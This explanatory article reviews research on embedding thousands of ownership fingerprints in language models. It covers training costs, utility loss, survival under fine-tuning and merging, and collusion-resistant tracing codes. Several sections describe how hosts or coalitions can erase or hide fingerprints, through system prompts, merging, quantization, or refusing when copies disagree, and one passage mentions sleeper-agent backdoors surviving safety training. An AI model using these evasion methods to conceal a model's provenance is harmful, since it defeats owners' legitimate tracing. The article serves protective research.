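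A Perinucleus response is less distinctive than a random token at any setting, so the owner needs more matches to be equally sure that a model is a copy. This is worthwhile if the owner can then embed thousands of fingerprints instead of a few hundred.

### Longer responses

A response can also be a phrase or a sentence. The owner chooses the first token by Perinucleus sampling and lets the unmarked model generate the rest. Nasery and colleagues tested this by having the model pick its most likely token at every step after the first.

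This adds little to what the model has to learn. The loss for a response of several tokens is the sum of the losses for each token, given the key and the tokens before it. Once the first token is in place, the model already assigns high probability to the rest, so most of the loss comes from the first token. An unrelated English sentence takes more learning, because the model has to learn both to start it in reply to the key and to continue it even though it has nothing to do with the question.

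Nasery and colleagues compared Perinucleus responses with unrelated sentences, using 1,024 fingerprints and responses of 1 to 16 tokens. Models kept much more of their utility with Perinucleus responses. The researchers suggest that owners could use the extra length to make responses more distinctive or to suit a style, such as humour.

Longer responses can help rule out unrelated models, which would have to match the wording as well as the first token. However, they do not improve the guarantee of 1/k, because the owner chooses only the first token at random and the rest follows automatically. An unmarked copy of the owner's model that happened to give that first token would probably continue the same way.

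### Responses from a smaller model

The shortlist normally comes from the model the owner wants to mark. Nasery and colleagues tested whether another model could supply it. They generated responses with two smaller Llama models, of about 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and trained the 8-billion-parameter model on sets of 1,024 and 4,096 of them.

The borrowed responses were as harmless as the model's own, but fewer of them survived later fine-tuning. Nasery and colleagues attribute this to how unlikely the responses were before training. The average −log p was 5.14 (a typical probability of about 0.6%) for responses from the 8-billion-parameter model itself, 5.58 (about 0.4%) for those from the 3-billion-parameter model and 6.12 (about 0.2%) for those from the smallest. Borrowing responses is therefore similar to raising the threshold slightly. All three probabilities are above the 1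 in 1,000 at which Sun, Aksitov and colleagues saw words begin to spread, which may be why utility did not suffer.

An owner might still use a small public model to produce the shortlists, accepting the lower persistence to make disputes easier to settle. A judge who checks responses picked with a hash function needs the model that produced the shortlists. If that model is the unmarked original, the owner may be reluctant to hand it over, since a leaked copy would contain no fingerprints.

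## How are the fingerprints trained in, and what do they cost the model?

Once the owner has chosen the pairs, ordinary fine-tuning puts them into the model. Nasery and colleagues use the standard loss, added up over all the fingerprints:

loss = −Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th key and yᵢ is its response. The sum covers only the responses, so the model learns to answer the keys but not to write them.

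Training the fingerprints into the model takes little compute. The code that Nasery and colleagues released goes through the fingerprint pairs 30 times by default. For 24,576 pairs of 17 tokens each, that is about 12.5 million tokens, a tiny fraction of the number used in pre-training.

The more serious harm is to the model's other abilities, because the loss measures only the fingerprints. A model that gave every fingerprint response correctly but could no longer add would get a perfect score. Researchers call this damage catastrophic forgetting. To limit it, Nasery and colleagues add two safeguards, one to keep the model's weights close to the original's and one to do the same for its outputs.

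### Averaging with the original weights

After every training step, the software replaces the model's weights with a weighted average:

new weights = 0.25 × trained weights + 0.75 × original weights

This cancels three quarters of the model's movement away from its starting point. A change from one step shrinks to a quarter of its size immediately, to a sixteenth after the next step, and so on. If every step pushed the weights by the same amount s, the total movement would level off at s/4 + s/16 + s/64 + … = s/3. The model therefore stays close to its starting point however long the training lasts.

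Nasery and colleagues note that averaging is equivalent to penalizing the squared distance between the new weights and the original ones. A short calculation shows why. Let d be the difference between the current and original weights, g the gradient (the direction in which the fingerprint loss rises fastest) and η the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. An ordinary step changes d to d − ηg. Averaging with a weight of λ on the original then multiplies the result by 1 − λ:

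d → (1 − λ)d − (1 − λ)ηg

Now suppose that the owner does not average, but adds a penalty of (μ/2)‖d‖² to the loss. The gradient of the penalty is μd, so a step with learning rate η′ gives:

d → d − η′(g + μd) = (1 − η′μ)d − η′g

The two results are identical if η′ = (1 − λ)η and μ = λ/((1 − λ)η). With λ = 0.75, averaging has the same effect as training at a quarter of the learning rate with a penalty of strength 3/η. A change to the weights lasts only if it helps the fingerprints enough to offset the penalty. The learning rate also matters more than usual, because halving it doubles the penalty's strength.

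The match is exact only for plain gradient descent. Common optimizers such as Adam scale the step for each weight separately. With these optimizers, averaging still pulls the model back towards the original, but the penalty is more complicated.

### Mixing in the model's own text

Averaging treats changes to all weights the same, although some weights affect the model's replies much more than others. The other safeguard, data mixing, addresses the replies directly by including text that the original model wrote, which makes up a quarter of the training data.

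The average loss on this text is the randomness of the original model's writing, which training can't change, plus the KL divergence between the original model's probabilities and the new ones, which is zero only if they are the same. Training on the model's own text therefore penalizes any drift from its original probabilities. The owner doesn't need the original training data, which helps a company that has fine-tuned somebody else's open-weight model and wants to mark the result. But data mixing mainly protects what appears in the samples. An ability that the model rarely shows without prompting, such as writing in a minor language, gets less protection.

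Nasery and colleagues tried various combinations of strengths for the two safeguards on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 fingerprints. They measured utility on TinyBenchmarks, a shortened set of standard tests, and found that a high weight on the original model was important. Stronger safeguards leave fewer fingerprints working after later fine-tuning, and the researchers chose the combination that gave the highest utility. Both safeguards are off by default in the released code.

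### How much utility the model loses

OpenLLM, the main measure of utility, averages the scores on six benchmarks:

- ARC: school science questions
- GSM8K: school mathematics problems in words
- HellaSwag: choosing the sensible continuation of a passage
- MMLU: exam questions from many subjects
- TruthfulQA: questions that invite common misconceptions
- Winogrande: working out what a pronoun or a gap in a sentence refers to

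The table shows the average for Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 fingerprints. All the keys are English sentences.

| Response | No safeguards | Both safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Random token | 43.5 | 55.8 |
| Perinucleus token | 58.0 | 61.1 |

The choice of response matters more than the safeguards. A model trained with Perinucleus responses and no safeguards scores higher than one trained with random responses and both safeguards. The safeguards add 12.3 points with random responses but only 3.1 with Perinucleus responses, which suggests that the safeguards and Perinucleus responses prevent much of the same damage. Nasery and colleagues switched the two safeguards on and off together, so the table does not show how much each contributes.

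Guessing would score about 25% on ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU and 50% on Winogrande, so a model that scores 43.5 has lost a large part of its ability.

The best score with 1,024 fingerprints is 61.1. The unmarked model probably scores about 62, the top mark on the chart in which Nasery and colleagues compare the designs, so the fingerprints probably lowered the score by about one point. They then raised the number of fingerprints in steps to 24,576 and report no significant drop in performance.

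The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that the method adds 24,576 fingerprints "without degrading the model's utility". The phrases "low loss in utility" and "minimal model degradation", which appear elsewhere in the paper, fit the results better. The model does lose a point or so, though many owners would accept that small loss in return for thousands of fingerprints.

The harm also varies widely between benchmarks, which the average doesn't show. Nasery and colleagues plot the scores of all three designs (Perinucleus, English keys with random responses, and gibberish) on a scale from about 64% to 65% for MMLU, compared with 30% to 50% for GSM8K and about 62% to 78% for Winogrande. Even the most damaging design therefore hardly changed the MMLU score, so an owner who tested a fingerprinted model only on MMLU could miss nearly all the harm.

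### Other models

The Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters also showed a negligible drop. The utility of Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell more, by about 5% in relative terms with up to 8,192 fingerprints. A model that scored 60 before would score 57 afterwards.

Nasery and colleagues call this drop low, but even with a third as many fingerprints, it is larger than the loss they describe for the main model. One possible reason is that the strengths of the safeguards were chosen for Llama-3.1-8B, and the other models might need different ones.

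The main experiments use the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, but the result for the Instruct version, which Meta trained to follow instructions, matters most in practice. An owner who licenses a model to a bank or a cloud company will usually supply one that already follows instructions, so a loss of around 5% is a more realistic expectation than no loss. The owner can measure the loss before releasing the copy and reduce the number of fingerprints if it is too large.

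### Adding weights or editing them

An owner can also leave the original weights unchanged and add new ones for the fingerprints. Nasery and colleagues widened the model's feed-forward layers, which hold most of its weights, and trained only the added weights. They tried expansions from 0.05% to 1% with 1,024 fingerprints and saw a gain in utility at 0.1%. In Llama-3.1-8B, a 0.1% expansion adds about 14 units to the 14,336 in each feed-forward layer.

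The new units also process ordinary text, so ordinary replies can change even though the old weights are frozen. Training has to make the new units respond to the keys and have little effect otherwise. According to Oh and colleagues, an owner can't combine this method with averaging, but either one works best with data mixing.

However, a host who opens the file can see that the layers are wider than the standard model's and may try to cut out the extra units. *From Construction to Injection* raises a similar objection to methods that store new knowledge in a separate module, because removing the module erases the fingerprints.

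That paper's preferred method is to edit existing weights. One version of the method finds the place in the model that handles a key, works out what the internal signal there should be, and changes the weights to produce it. It removes any part of the change that would affect the signals for unrelated knowledge. Its loss also differs from that of standard fine-tuning, which keeps pushing a response's probability towards 1 even after the response has become the model's first choice. The editing loss includes a term that drops to zero once the response scores higher than the strongest alternative by a set margin. Another term still raises the probabilities of several acceptable responses to each key, and a third limits the size of the change.

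### Why the number is limited

The number of fingerprints a model can hold might be limited by its storage capacity or by how much adding them disrupts what it has already learned. Storage capacity is unlikely to be the limit, because the fingerprints contain little information relative to what the model can store.

Specifying one of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary takes about 17 bits, so the responses to 24,576 keys, one token each, come to about 418,000 bits, or 52 kilobytes. In *Physics of Language Models*, a 2024 study of how many facts models can memorize, Allen-Zhu and Li estimate a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters could then store 16 billion bits, about 38,000 times what the responses need. Even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, the responses would take up less than 3% of the model's capacity.

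The figure of 17 bits is too high for Perinucleus responses, whose average −log p of 5.14 corresponds to only about 7.4 bits. But the model also has to recognise the keys. Even if it stored all 16 tokens of every key verbatim, the total would rise to about 7 million bits, less than 0.05% of the estimated capacity.

This comparison is imperfect because Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on invented facts, whereas Llama-3.1-8B had already learned from a huge amount of text, and nobody knows how much capacity it had left for fingerprints.

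The differences between designs are better evidence, because they don't depend on that number. Gibberish fingerprints did the least damage, but they would have done the most if storage were scarce, because gibberish keys contain more information than English sentences and random responses to them take the same 17 bits. With English keys, Perinucleus responses raised the limit almost a hundredfold, from about 256 fingerprints to at least 24,576, while the information per response differs by little more than a factor of two. The 1-billion-parameter model's performance also hardly dropped, though it has about an eighth of the space of the largest model.

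All of this suggests that the fingerprints interfere with the model's other replies, which depend on the same weights. Such interference also explains why sensible responses, averaging and extra weights all help, even though only the extra weights add storage space.

Interference weakens fingerprints gradually rather than setting a sharp limit on their number. Nasery and colleagues found that as the number of fingerprints grows, the marked model gives each fingerprint's response a lower probability on average, because the safeguards keep the weights from moving far enough to fit them all firmly. The owner can relax the safeguards and lose utility, or keep them and accept weaker fingerprints, which are more likely to disappear when a host fine-tunes the copy. The largest number they report testing on Llama-3.1-8B is 24,576, and the model may be able to hold more.

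### What the benchmarks leave out

Five of the six OpenLLM benchmarks are multiple choice. The sixth, GSM8K, requires the model to write out a solution, usually a few lines long. Many hosts now want models for longer work, such as reasoning through a hard problem over many pages or acting as an agent that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor.

Small amounts of damage can add up in such work. If fingerprinting made a model take one extra wrong step in every thousand, its score on questions with short answers would barely change, but a task of 1,000 steps would contain at least one extra error 63% of the time. An agent may notice and correct some of these errors, so the loss in finished tasks could be smaller, or it could be larger if fingerprinting had weakened the model's ability to correct itself. Benchmarks with short answers can't distinguish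 between these cases.

Later fingerprinting papers use a wider range of tests, but the tests aren't much longer. *EverTracer* (2025) compares marked and unmarked models on 16 tasks without worked examples, including science questions and tests of whether one sentence follows from another. The 2026 version of *From Construction to Injection* uses four sets of short questions, two sets of open-ended requests, and the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text. The open-ended requests are useful because the model has to write whole replies, which would reveal stray words or awkward phrasing. But neither these requests nor the perplexity measure shows whether a marked model can still finish a long task.

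The main result leaves a further gap because it uses a base model, which a host would normally fine-tune before offering it to users. The host therefore cares how well the marked copy performs after fine-tuning. A marked model might score as well as the original straight after fingerprinting but learn new tasks less well, and benchmarks run at that point would not reveal this.

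## Do the fingerprints survive fine-tuning, merging and changes in serving?

A host who fine-tunes a model, merges it with another or changes how it is served may disable some of its fingerprints without meaning to.

### The Alpaca test

Nasery and colleagues fine-tune the fingerprinted model for two passes over Alpaca, a public set of about 52,000 instructions with replies. They then send the model every key. Persistence is the share of keys for which the model's most likely next token is still the fingerprint response.

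Of the 8,192 Perinucleus fingerprints put into Llama-3.1-8B, over 60% survived, or at least 4,900. With 1,024 fingerprints, 77% survived, or about 790. The larger set lost a greater share of its fingerprints but left the owner with about six times as many that work.

The share falls because, under the safeguards described earlier, the model learns each fingerprint less firmly when there are more of them. Suppose the model gives one fingerprint's response a probability of 0.90 and the next most likely response 0.05, while for another fingerprint these probabilities are 0.40 and 0.35. If later training shifts a few percentage points from each fingerprint's response to the alternative, only the first fingerprint's response is still the most likely.

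The same example shows that a "lost" fingerprint may not be entirely gone. A response that becomes the second most likely fails the test, but a service that samples tokens at random might still return it a third of the time.

The survival figure is for 8,192 fingerprints, a third of the 24,576 in the paper's headline claim. The surviving share would presumably be lower with that many, but even if it dropped to 40%, the owner would have about 9,800 working fingerprints.

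Smaller models did not do consistently worse. The 1-billion-parameter Llama kept close to half of its 8,192 fingerprints. When each model had 1,024 fingerprints, the smaller models kept a larger share than the 8-billion-parameter one. Nasery and colleagues call this surprising but do not explain it.

### What the safeguards cost in persistence

The safeguards that protect utility also make fingerprints easier to erase. The table shows the share of 1,024 fingerprints, all with English keys, that survived the Alpaca test.

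| Response | No safeguards | Both safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Random token | 39.8% | 8.9% |
| Perinucleus token | 97.1% | 77% |

With Perinucleus responses, the safeguards raised the benchmark score from 58.0 to 61.1 and cut persistence by about 20 points. Averaging with the original weights pulls each response back towards its old probability, so it ends up only slightly more likely than the alternatives. An owner who cares more about persistence than utility could choose weaker safeguards.

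Embedding more fingerprints looks better than dropping the safeguards. Dropping them would preserve about 200 more of the 1,024 fingerprints but lower utility by three points. Keeping them and embedding 8,192 fingerprints leaves over 4,900 working, with little further loss of utility.

Trained-in watermarks face a similar conflict. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, which Nasery and Oh helped write, retests the French watermark of Gloaguen and colleagues at different strengths. At half its original strength, the watermark remained detectable after every change tested, but the model's perplexity on French text was still more than twice that of the unmarked model. At a quarter of its original strength, at least one of those changes made it undetectable.

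### The amount and subject of the new data

Persistence fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of Alpaca examples, so each doubling of the data lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. Most of the loss therefore comes from the first examples, and a host who doubles an already large training set lowers persistence only a little more.

The subject of the data also matters. When Nasery and colleagues repeated the test with MathInstruct, a set of mathematics problems about four times the size of Alpaca, the model lost fewer fingerprints, even after they cut MathInstruct to 50,000 examples. They suspect mathematics problems interfere less because they look less like the keys, which are ordinary English sentences.

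*From Construction to Injection* offers some supporting evidence from a different kind of fingerprint. The researchers edited ten fingerprints into each of three models by two methods, then fine-tuned the models on 6,000 examples from either Alpaca or MathInstruct. Alpaca erased more fingerprints than MathInstruct in five of the six combinations of model and method. The keys mixed several languages, so a resemblance to ordinary English sentences cannot fully explain why Alpaca erased more.

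Research on skills also finds that the subject of later training matters. *Mind the Domain Gap* (2026) taught models mathematics by either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. It then trained them further on mathematics, code or summarization. The models taught by reinforcement learning kept more of their mathematical skill, and their advantage was about 23 percentage points larger after summarization than after mathematics.

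A host who adapts the model to a specialised task may leave more fingerprints intact than one who teaches it general conversation, so an owner who knows the host's plans can take this into account.

It is hard to predict from a fingerprint's text whether it will last. Nasery and colleagues found that the original model assigned similar probabilities to forgotten and retained fingerprints, for both keys and responses. Only after fingerprinting did the probabilities differ, with the marked model assigning lower ones to the forgotten responses.

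As a simple precaution, the owner can measure the probability of every response before releasing a copy and save the strongest fingerprints for important tests. Selecting fingerprints this way could slightly weaken the guarantee against false accusations, which assumes that each response is chosen at random from its shortlist. If likelier tokens were easier to teach, the strongest fingerprints would include too many of them. The similar starting probabilities suggest that this bias would be small.

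### Rehearsing the host's fine-tuning

Nasery and colleagues also tried to make fingerprints last longer by rehearsing a host's fine-tuning while they embed them. They call this meta-learning. Each round of training works as follows:

1. Copy the model's current weights, θ, to a temporary model with weights θ̂.
2. Fine-tune the temporary model for a few steps on unrelated data, as a host might.
3. Calculate the gradient of the fingerprint loss for the current model, g. This shows how to change the weights so that the fingerprints work now.
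4. Calculate the same gradient for the temporary model, ĝ. This shows how to change the weights so that the fingerprints work after fine-tuning.
5. Update the current model using both gradients, θ → θ − αg − βĝ, where α and β set the size of each correction. Then discard the temporary model and start again.

The fourth step applies the temporary model's gradient directly to the current model, as if a small change in θ produced the same change in θ̂. This approximation is reasonable when the simulated fine-tuning is short. An exact calculation would trace how each change to θ affects the result of the simulated fine-tuning, which would take far too much computation for a large model. Even with the approximation, training is slower because every round includes a small fine-tuning run.

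With 1,024 fingerprints, meta-learning raised persistence from 97.1% to 99.3%, so the model lost roughly 7 fingerprints instead of 30. The benchmark score also rose from 58.0 to 58.7.

However, both scores come from training without the two safeguards, where persistence was already close to its maximum. An improvement would be most useful to an owner who uses the safeguards to get higher utility, because persistence then starts at 77%. The experiment doesn't show how much of the missing 23% a rehearsal would recover.

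### Merging with another model

Model merging combines the weights of two models with the same structure. Developers use it to get the abilities of both without further training. In the simplest form, linear merging, each new weight is λ times the fingerprinted model's weight plus (1 − λ) times the other model's.

Nasery and colleagues merged a copy of Llama-3.1-8B containing 1,024 fingerprints with two unmarked models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the base model itself. The table shows the share of fingerprints that survived linear merging.

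| Weight on the marked model (λ) | Merged with the Instruct model | Merged with the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| 0.7 | 86.2% | 89.8% |
| 0.5 | 61.1% | 74.1% |
| 0.2 | 10.6% | 11.7% |
| 0.1 | 4.5% | 4.9% |

They also tried SLERP, which moves between the two sets of weights along an arc instead of a straight line. The results were within about two points of those from linear merging whenever the marked model had at least half the weight.

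Merging with the base model at λ = 0.5 halves every change that fingerprinting made to the weights, and 74% of the fingerprints survive. Merging with the Instruct model halves those changes too, but it also adds half of the changes from Meta's own later training, which lowers survival by another 13 percentage points, to 61%.

Nasery and colleagues focus on λ values of 0.5 and above because giving the marked model too little weight would hurt the merged model's performance. That argument holds when the marked model is the better of the two. A host who merges it with an equally good related model might lose little general ability at λ = 0.2, though the merged model would also contain little of the owner's work.

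At that weight, about 109 of the 1,024 fingerprints survive merging with the Instruct model. These matches may still give the owner evidence, because the unmarked base model would match none if it always picked its most likely token, which Perinucleus sampling never chooses as a response. But the owner can no longer rely on the proof, because the guarantee for k = 3 allows for an innocent model that matches a third of the keys, or 341, far more than the 109 that survive.

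### System prompts

Most services put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's input. The owner can't see this prompt, and it changes the context in which the key appears. Adding a system prompt cut detection from 99.2% to 55.1% in Nasery and colleagues' model with 1,024 fingerprints, and from 99.3% to 54.2% in one with 4,096.

A loss of this size would defeat the tests considered earlier. If each fingerprint worked 55% of the time, independently of the others, a rule requiring 60 matches out of 100 would miss the copy about four times in five. The owner could lower the threshold to about 44%, halfway between 55% and the one third an innocent model might reach, but keeping the risk of a false accusation to one in a million would then take about 590 keys instead of 98.

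Nasery and colleagues solve the problem by including various system prompts when they train the fingerprints into a model, so that it learns to give the fingerprint response with or without a system prompt. Detection with a system prompt then rose to about 98.5% in both models, and detection without one fell by half a percentage point or less.

This works only if the host's instructions let the model begin its reply with the fingerprint token. If a host tells the model to begin every reply with a greeting, the greeting will appear where the owner expects the token. The owner could look for the token anywhere in the reply, but an unrelated model would then have many more chances to produce it by coincidence.

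Sun and colleagues tested the scheme with 1,024 fingerprints on three models under four kinds of system prompt, including one for step-by-step reasoning. The ownership check failed in 11 of the 12 combinations, so ordinary instructions can hide a fingerprinted model from its owner.

### Sampling and compression

A host can also try to hide the fingerprints by raising the sampling temperature, but Nasery and colleagues found that this reduced the model's utility faster than it reduced detection. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the scheme passed at temperatures of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 in all three models.

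Nasery and colleagues suggest two ways to improve detection at high temperatures. The owner can send each key several times, or train the model to give either of two responses to it. Both weaken the guarantee against false accusations. With a shortlist of three tokens (k = 3), an innocent model that gave a different shortlisted token each time would be certain to match within three attempts. Accepting either of two responses would raise the limit on the chance of a false match in a single attempt from one third to two thirds. Either method would therefore require a wider shortlist.

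Fingerprints can also be harder to detect in models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, found that methods based on a model's text became less reliable as the temperature rose. These methods were particularly weak on reasoning models, which they attribute to random differences that build up over a long reply. They compared intrinsic fingerprints, not embedded pairs. A one-token response at the start of a reply avoids that build-up, but the owner might never see it if the host shows users only the final answer.

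Quantization, which compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, is a more common change. The scheme passed Sun and colleagues' check in all three models at 8 bits, but in only one at 4 bits. *CTCC* (2025) reports that Instructional Fingerprinting and Chain & Hash, which use far fewer pairs, lost little effectiveness at either precision. A large set may be more vulnerable because the model favors each response by a smaller margin, so a smaller rounding error is enough to change its top token.

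### How other schemes compare

Other researchers have tested whether smaller sets of fingerprints persist, and their results range from complete loss to no loss. The table gives examples.

| Scheme and source | Fingerprints | Later change to the model | Share still working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perinucleus, Nasery and colleagues | 1,024 | Fine-tuning on Alpaca | 77% |
| Perinucleus, Nasery and colleagues | 8,192 | Fine-tuning on Alpaca | Over 60% |
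| MCEdit, *From Construction to Injection* | 10 | Removal of 40% of weights | 90% |
| MCEdit, *From Construction to Injection* | 200 | Removal of 40% of weights | 75.8% |

MCEdit (multi-candidate editing) edits existing weights and accepts several responses to each key, so if a later change suppresses one response, another can take its place. The researchers tested the larger sets by pruning, which sets the least important weights to zero. As with Perinucleus fingerprints, a smaller share survived as the set grew, but the number of survivors rose from 9 to about 150. They fine-tuned only models with ten fingerprints, and 56% to 100% of the fingerprints survived, depending on the model, the data and the editing method.

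*PREE* (Yue, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which also edits fingerprints into the weights, found the opposite. Each key is an ordinary question preceded by an invented historical source, and the response is an invented place name, "Virendale". After fine-tuning on Alpaca with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights instead of changing them all, Llama-3-8B still gave the response to 57% of 100 keys, 53% of 250 and 89% of 500.

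The shared response probably explains why the largest set did best. All the keys train the model on one rule, that a question with an invented source gets an invented place name, so extra examples can strengthen the rule. Perinucleus fingerprints have separate responses, and learning one does little to help the model learn the next. The 500 keys therefore act more like one fingerprint with 500 triggers, and a host who noticed "Virendale" could block them all.

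*DNF* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned marked copies of Mistral-7B on 5,000 examples from Dolly, another instruction dataset. Chain & Hash fell from 90% to zero, while Instructional Fingerprinting stayed at 100%. Fine-tuning on 5,000 conversations from a different dataset gave the same results. *DNF*'s own scheme, which responds to a combination of writing style and hidden cues, kept between 34% and 98%, depending on the style and the data.

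Yet Instructional Fingerprinting's success rate fell to zero in Yue and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, even after fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples. The two teams share members, and both used LoRA and put the gibberish keys inside a conversation. The amount of data can't explain the difference, since the smaller set removed more of the fingerprints. The choice of model is an obvious possible cause, but the training settings may also have differed.

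Another reason Yue and colleagues give for why their figures look so much worse than the original ones is that the near-perfect results for Instructional Fingerprinting came from a version whose test needs access to the suspect model's weights. The version that works through an API kept only about 40% in the original experiments.

The paper's own method also did worse when other researchers tested it. Scalable Fingerprinting reports that 97% of 100 fingerprints in Qwen2.5-7B survived fine-tuning on Alpaca. In MCEdit's test of ten fingerprints in the newer Qwen3-8B, an average of 68% survived fine-tuning on Alpaca and mathematics.

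Results for Perinucleus fingerprints have reversed in a similar way. When Sun and colleagues put 1,024 of these fingerprints into Qwen2.5-3B and fine-tuned separate copies on Alpaca, Dolly, mathematics problems and French conversations, the ownership check failed on every copy.

A copy can fail the check even if many of its fingerprints still work. A test with 1,024 keys and k = 3 needs 401 matches to keep the worst-case risk of a false claim below one in a thousand, so a copy with 350 working fingerprints would fail. But a copy that kept 77% of its fingerprints, as in Nasery and colleagues' test, would have passed easily, so the threshold alone can't explain the difference.

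The way Sun and colleagues embedded the fingerprints may account for more of the difference. They used LoRA with matched settings for every scheme, which makes the comparison fair but differs from Nasery and colleagues' method. They also used a different family of models. The 77% figure may therefore still hold for the original setup, but Sun and colleagues' result shows that an owner can't assume the same persistence with another model or training method. To be safe, an owner would need to fine-tune a marked copy in several ways before release and count how many fingerprints survive.

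### Heavier training

Fine-tuning on Alpaca is a light test by present standards. The dataset dates from 2023 and contains only instructions with model replies, whereas a typical recipe now combines supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning, according to *WildTrace* (2026). Direct preference optimization trains the model on pairs of replies to raise the probability of the better one relative to the worse one.

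Reinforcement learning could do less damage to fingerprints, or more. The model learns from its own attempts at a task, so if the keys never come up, nothing directly makes their responses less likely. But a long run can still change the weights that the fingerprints depend on, and a fingerprint could easily be lost if its response is only slightly more likely than the alternatives.

Backdoors work in much the same way as fingerprints, and Nasery and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors survived safety training. This is somewhat encouraging, but those experiments involved only two backdoors, and a model can retain two much more reliably than 8,192.

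Tests of fingerprints have been slow to adopt current training practice. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (May 2026) still relies on Alpaca and a set of medical conversations, and reports that most models kept nearly all their fingerprints. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) studies backdoors in agents under conditions closer to current practice. A developer fine-tunes a model on records of successful tasks, then trains it by reinforcement learning as it carries out tasks itself. Applying the same two stages to a model with thousands of fingerprints would be a much harder test than fine-tuning on Alpaca.

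Such tests are cheaper for intrinsic fingerprints, because researchers can use models that others have already trained. *AttnDiff* (2026), for example, tests its method on public descendants of Llama-2-7B trained with reinforcement learning or direct preference optimization. Embedded fingerprints must be added before the later training starts, so anyone testing them has to pay for that training.

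## What happens when recipients pool their copies?

In the semi-open case, recipients can compare their differently marked copies to find and avoid the marks. A group that does this is called a coalition, and c is the number of copies it holds. A single company can also form a coalition by signing up under several names and collecting a copy for each.

### Why separate fingerprints fail

If no two copies share a fingerprint, the owner can identify a recipient who leaks a copy alone, but the scheme fails against two who cooperate. Their copies come from the same model, so they usually give the same reply to the same text. When the owner sends a key from one recipient's set, only that recipient's copy gives the fingerprint response, and the two can detect the test because their copies' replies differ.

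Even without knowing any keys, the recipients can run both copies behind one service, compare the replies to every query, and refuse to answer when the replies differ. Every key then produces a refusal, however many fingerprints each copy contains.

Because the recipients have the weights, they can also compare the probability of every token. Fingerprint training turns an uncommon token into the most likely one, so its probability differs greatly between a copy that has the fingerprint and one that doesn't. The copies will also sometimes differ on ordinary queries, because their training differed slightly. A coalition that reacts to every difference will therefore withhold or change some harmless replies.

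### What a coalition can do

Cheng and colleagues and Nasery and colleagues analyse coalitions that run all their copies on each query and then choose a reply by a fixed rule:

- Refusal on disagreement: the service answers only if every copy gives the same reply.
- Majority answer: the service gives the reply that most of the copies give.
- Minority answer: the service gives the reply that the fewest copies give.

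The minority rule would be foolish if each copy had its own fingerprints, because it would reveal all of them to the owner. It makes sense only if the owner has put the same fingerprint in several copies. The rule then hides the fingerprints that most members share and reveals those that only one member has, which divides the evidence among the members and leaves little against any one of them.

A coalition can also mix these rules, giving the fingerprint response to some keys and hiding it for others. The proof by Nasery and colleagues accounts for the mix that makes coalition members hardest to tell from innocent recipients.

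The proof assumes that if every copy in the coalition gives the same reply, the service must give that reply too. This unanimity assumption is reasonable because a query on which all the copies agree looks like any other query. A possible defence is therefore to put some fingerprints in several copies each, so that all the copies in a coalition will sometimes give the same fingerprint response without the coalition noticing.

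### How to trace a leaked film

The same problem arises with films, music and software. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) illustrates it with a distributor who sends a film to reviewers before its release. The distributor makes two slightly different versions of many scenes and gives each reviewer a different combination. If one reviewer leaks the film, the combination identifies the copy. Eleven scenes are enough for 2,048 reviewers, because they give 2¹¹ combinations.

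Reviewers who compare their copies can find the scenes that differ and assemble a new film from them. Boneh and Shaw (1998), in *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*, set out this problem and gave a general way to assign the versions so that the distributor can still trace the leak. Work in this field usually relies on the marking assumption: colluders can change a scene only if their copies of it differ, because otherwise they see nothing to change. The unanimity assumption plays the same role for language models.

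Laarhoven and de Weger (2013) note in *Discrete Distributions in the Tardos Scheme, Revisited* that no assignment can make tracing certain. Given any three reviewers, suppose a leaked film uses the version of each scene that at least two of them have. Any two of the three could have assembled it, because at least one of the two has the version used in each scene. The distributor can't tell which pair did it, and each reviewer is innocent if the other two did, so the distributor can at best make errors very rare.

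Tardos (2003) did this with far fewer scenes in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* by relying heavily on chance. For n users, c colluders and an error rate of ε, his code needs a number of scenes proportional to c² log(n/ε). Boneh and Shaw's code needs roughly the square of that number. Tardos also proved that no code can improve on his by more than a constant factor.

Laarhoven and de Weger (2011) describe the method in *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes*. For each scene, the distributor draws a secret number between 0 and 1, usually close to one end of the range. This is the chance that a reviewer gets version A of the scene, and the distributor makes a separate random choice for each reviewer. When a leaked film turns up, the distributor scores every reviewer on every scene. If p is the chance that a reviewer got the version in the leaked film, the points are:

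same version: +√((1 − p)/p)

other version: −√(p/(1 − p))

Suppose the leaked film contains a version of a scene that only 10% of reviewers got. A reviewer who got the same version gains 3 points, and one who got the other version loses a third of a point. An innocent reviewer's average score for the scene is then 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × ⅓ = 0. The average is zero for every scene, whatever the colluders do, because their choices don't depend on which versions an innocent reviewer received.

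The colluders' scores do rise. In large coalitions, their combined total grows by at least about 2/π, or 0.64 points, per scene, so at least one member averages 2/(πc) points or more. After ℓ scenes that member has at least 2ℓ/(πc) points. An innocent reviewer's score varies around zero with a standard deviation of √ℓ, and the chance that it exceeds a threshold Z is roughly exp(−Z²/2ℓ). Keeping this chance below ε/n requires a threshold of √(2ℓ ln(n/ε)). The guilty member passes the threshold once

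ℓ = (π²/2) c² ln(n/ε)

The number of scenes, ℓ, grows with the square of c because each member's share of the evidence shrinks as 1/c, while the random variation in innocent scores grows only as √ℓ.

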